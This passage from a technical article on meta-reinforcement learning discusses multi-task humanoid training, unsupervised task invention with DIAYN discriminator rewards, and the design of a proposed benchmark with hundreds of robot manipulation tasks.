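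The second line is a worst case because it assumes that model-free methods share nothing useful between tasks. In the scores that Liu, Ye and colleagues report, however, Nauman and colleagues' model-free method did better on six of nine humanoid tasks when it trained on all of them together than when it trained on each alone.

To test their method, they trained a simulated humanoid on one, four or nine tasks for the same total number of steps. Average returns on the same eight tasks rose each time they added tasks. This supports training on more tasks, but it doesn't test generalization, because the agent had practised all eight. The tasks also share one body and mostly involve moving it around, so most of the physics is the same, whereas the arm in Meta-World has to handle objects that move differently, such as a drawer and a faucet. The returns are also calculated from HumanoidBench's rewards,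 which have known flaws.

### Letting the agent invent its own tasks

Gupta and colleagues removed the need for people to supply training rewards. Their agent first learns a set of distinguishable skills with a method called DIAYN. The program gives the policy a random skill number z, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent reaches. The reward is

r_z(s) = log D(z|s)

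where D(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct number. If it is 90% sure, the reward is −0.11. If it is guessing among four skills, the reward is −1.39. The agent therefore learns to go to different places for different numbers. Gupta and colleagues then discard the policy, keep the discriminator as a source of training rewards, and train MAML on them. (Goal-reaching methods also invent their own practice tasks, but people then have to specify each new task as a goal.)

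They tested the method on moving a point in a plane, making a two-legged "cheetah" run at a given speed and making a four-legged "ant" walk to a target. On all three, the agent learned new tasks faster than one that started from scratch. On the first two, it eventually matched an agent trained on hand-designed tasks, though that agent learned faster at first. On the ant, the agent trained on hand-designed tasks still did better. Even a discriminator with random weights produced useful training tasks for the point and the ant, so some of the benefit came from practising in the same surroundings.

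The agent still needs a real reward on the new task. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* also describes the reverse case, in which the agent has rewards in training but none on the new task.

In Gupta and colleagues' theory, the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know which goals people are likely to want is to try all of them equally often. With 100 possible goals, the agent then takes 100 episodes on average to find the right one. If people only want four of the 100, an agent trained on those four needs four episodes on average.

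For a robot arm, the difference could be much larger. An arm can satisfy the discriminator by holding its hand in a different place for each skill, without touching the drawer. People care about only a tiny share of the states an arm can reach, and most of the states they care about involve objects. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds its training tasks from the agent's camera-based experience and updates them as the agent learns. This ensures that the tasks are possible, but they may not be useful to people.

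Like behavioural foundation models, the method assumes that only the reward changes, so training an agent at an empty table wouldn't prepare it to use a drawer. Unsupervised training therefore seems most useful as preparation, before a smaller set of human-chosen tasks directs the agent towards useful behaviour.

### A test with hundreds of manipulation tasks

Researchers would need several hundred distinct manipulation tasks to test whether more tasks would help robots. They could reserve 100 for testing and train on sets of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 of the rest, with each larger set including the smaller ones. If success varied between tasks as much as it did for MAML on ML10, using 100 test tasks would reduce the standard error from about 8 percentage points to about 2.

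The rewards would have to be equally good for every task. If designers wrote the first 50 carefully and rushed the rest, the rushed ones could hide the benefit of more tasks. One possible standard is that an ordinary algorithm must reach 90% success on each task when it trains on that task alone. If each reward took 20 hours, an invented figure, 500 tasks would take 10,000 hours. A language model could write the rewards instead, but at Eureka's 400 training runs per task, 500 tasks would require 200,000 runs.

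Researchers should also keep the number of object positions per task fixed, so that gains from new layouts aren't mistaken for gains from new tasks. They should run the comparison once with the same total practice and once with the same practice per task, because adding tasks either leaves less practice for each or increases the total. At least one of the methods must master the training tasks. If that method's success on the test tasks kept rising up to 400 training tasks, a shortage of tasks and rewards would be a large part of the problem. If it mastered 400 training tasks and still failed on new ones, the learning method would be the more likely cause.

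Researchers should also vary the information the agent gets about each new task. They could give it a dense reward, a success label at the end of each episode, or a score from a learned judge. If it adapted well only with the dense reward, people would still have to write one for every new task, however many tasks the agent had trained on.
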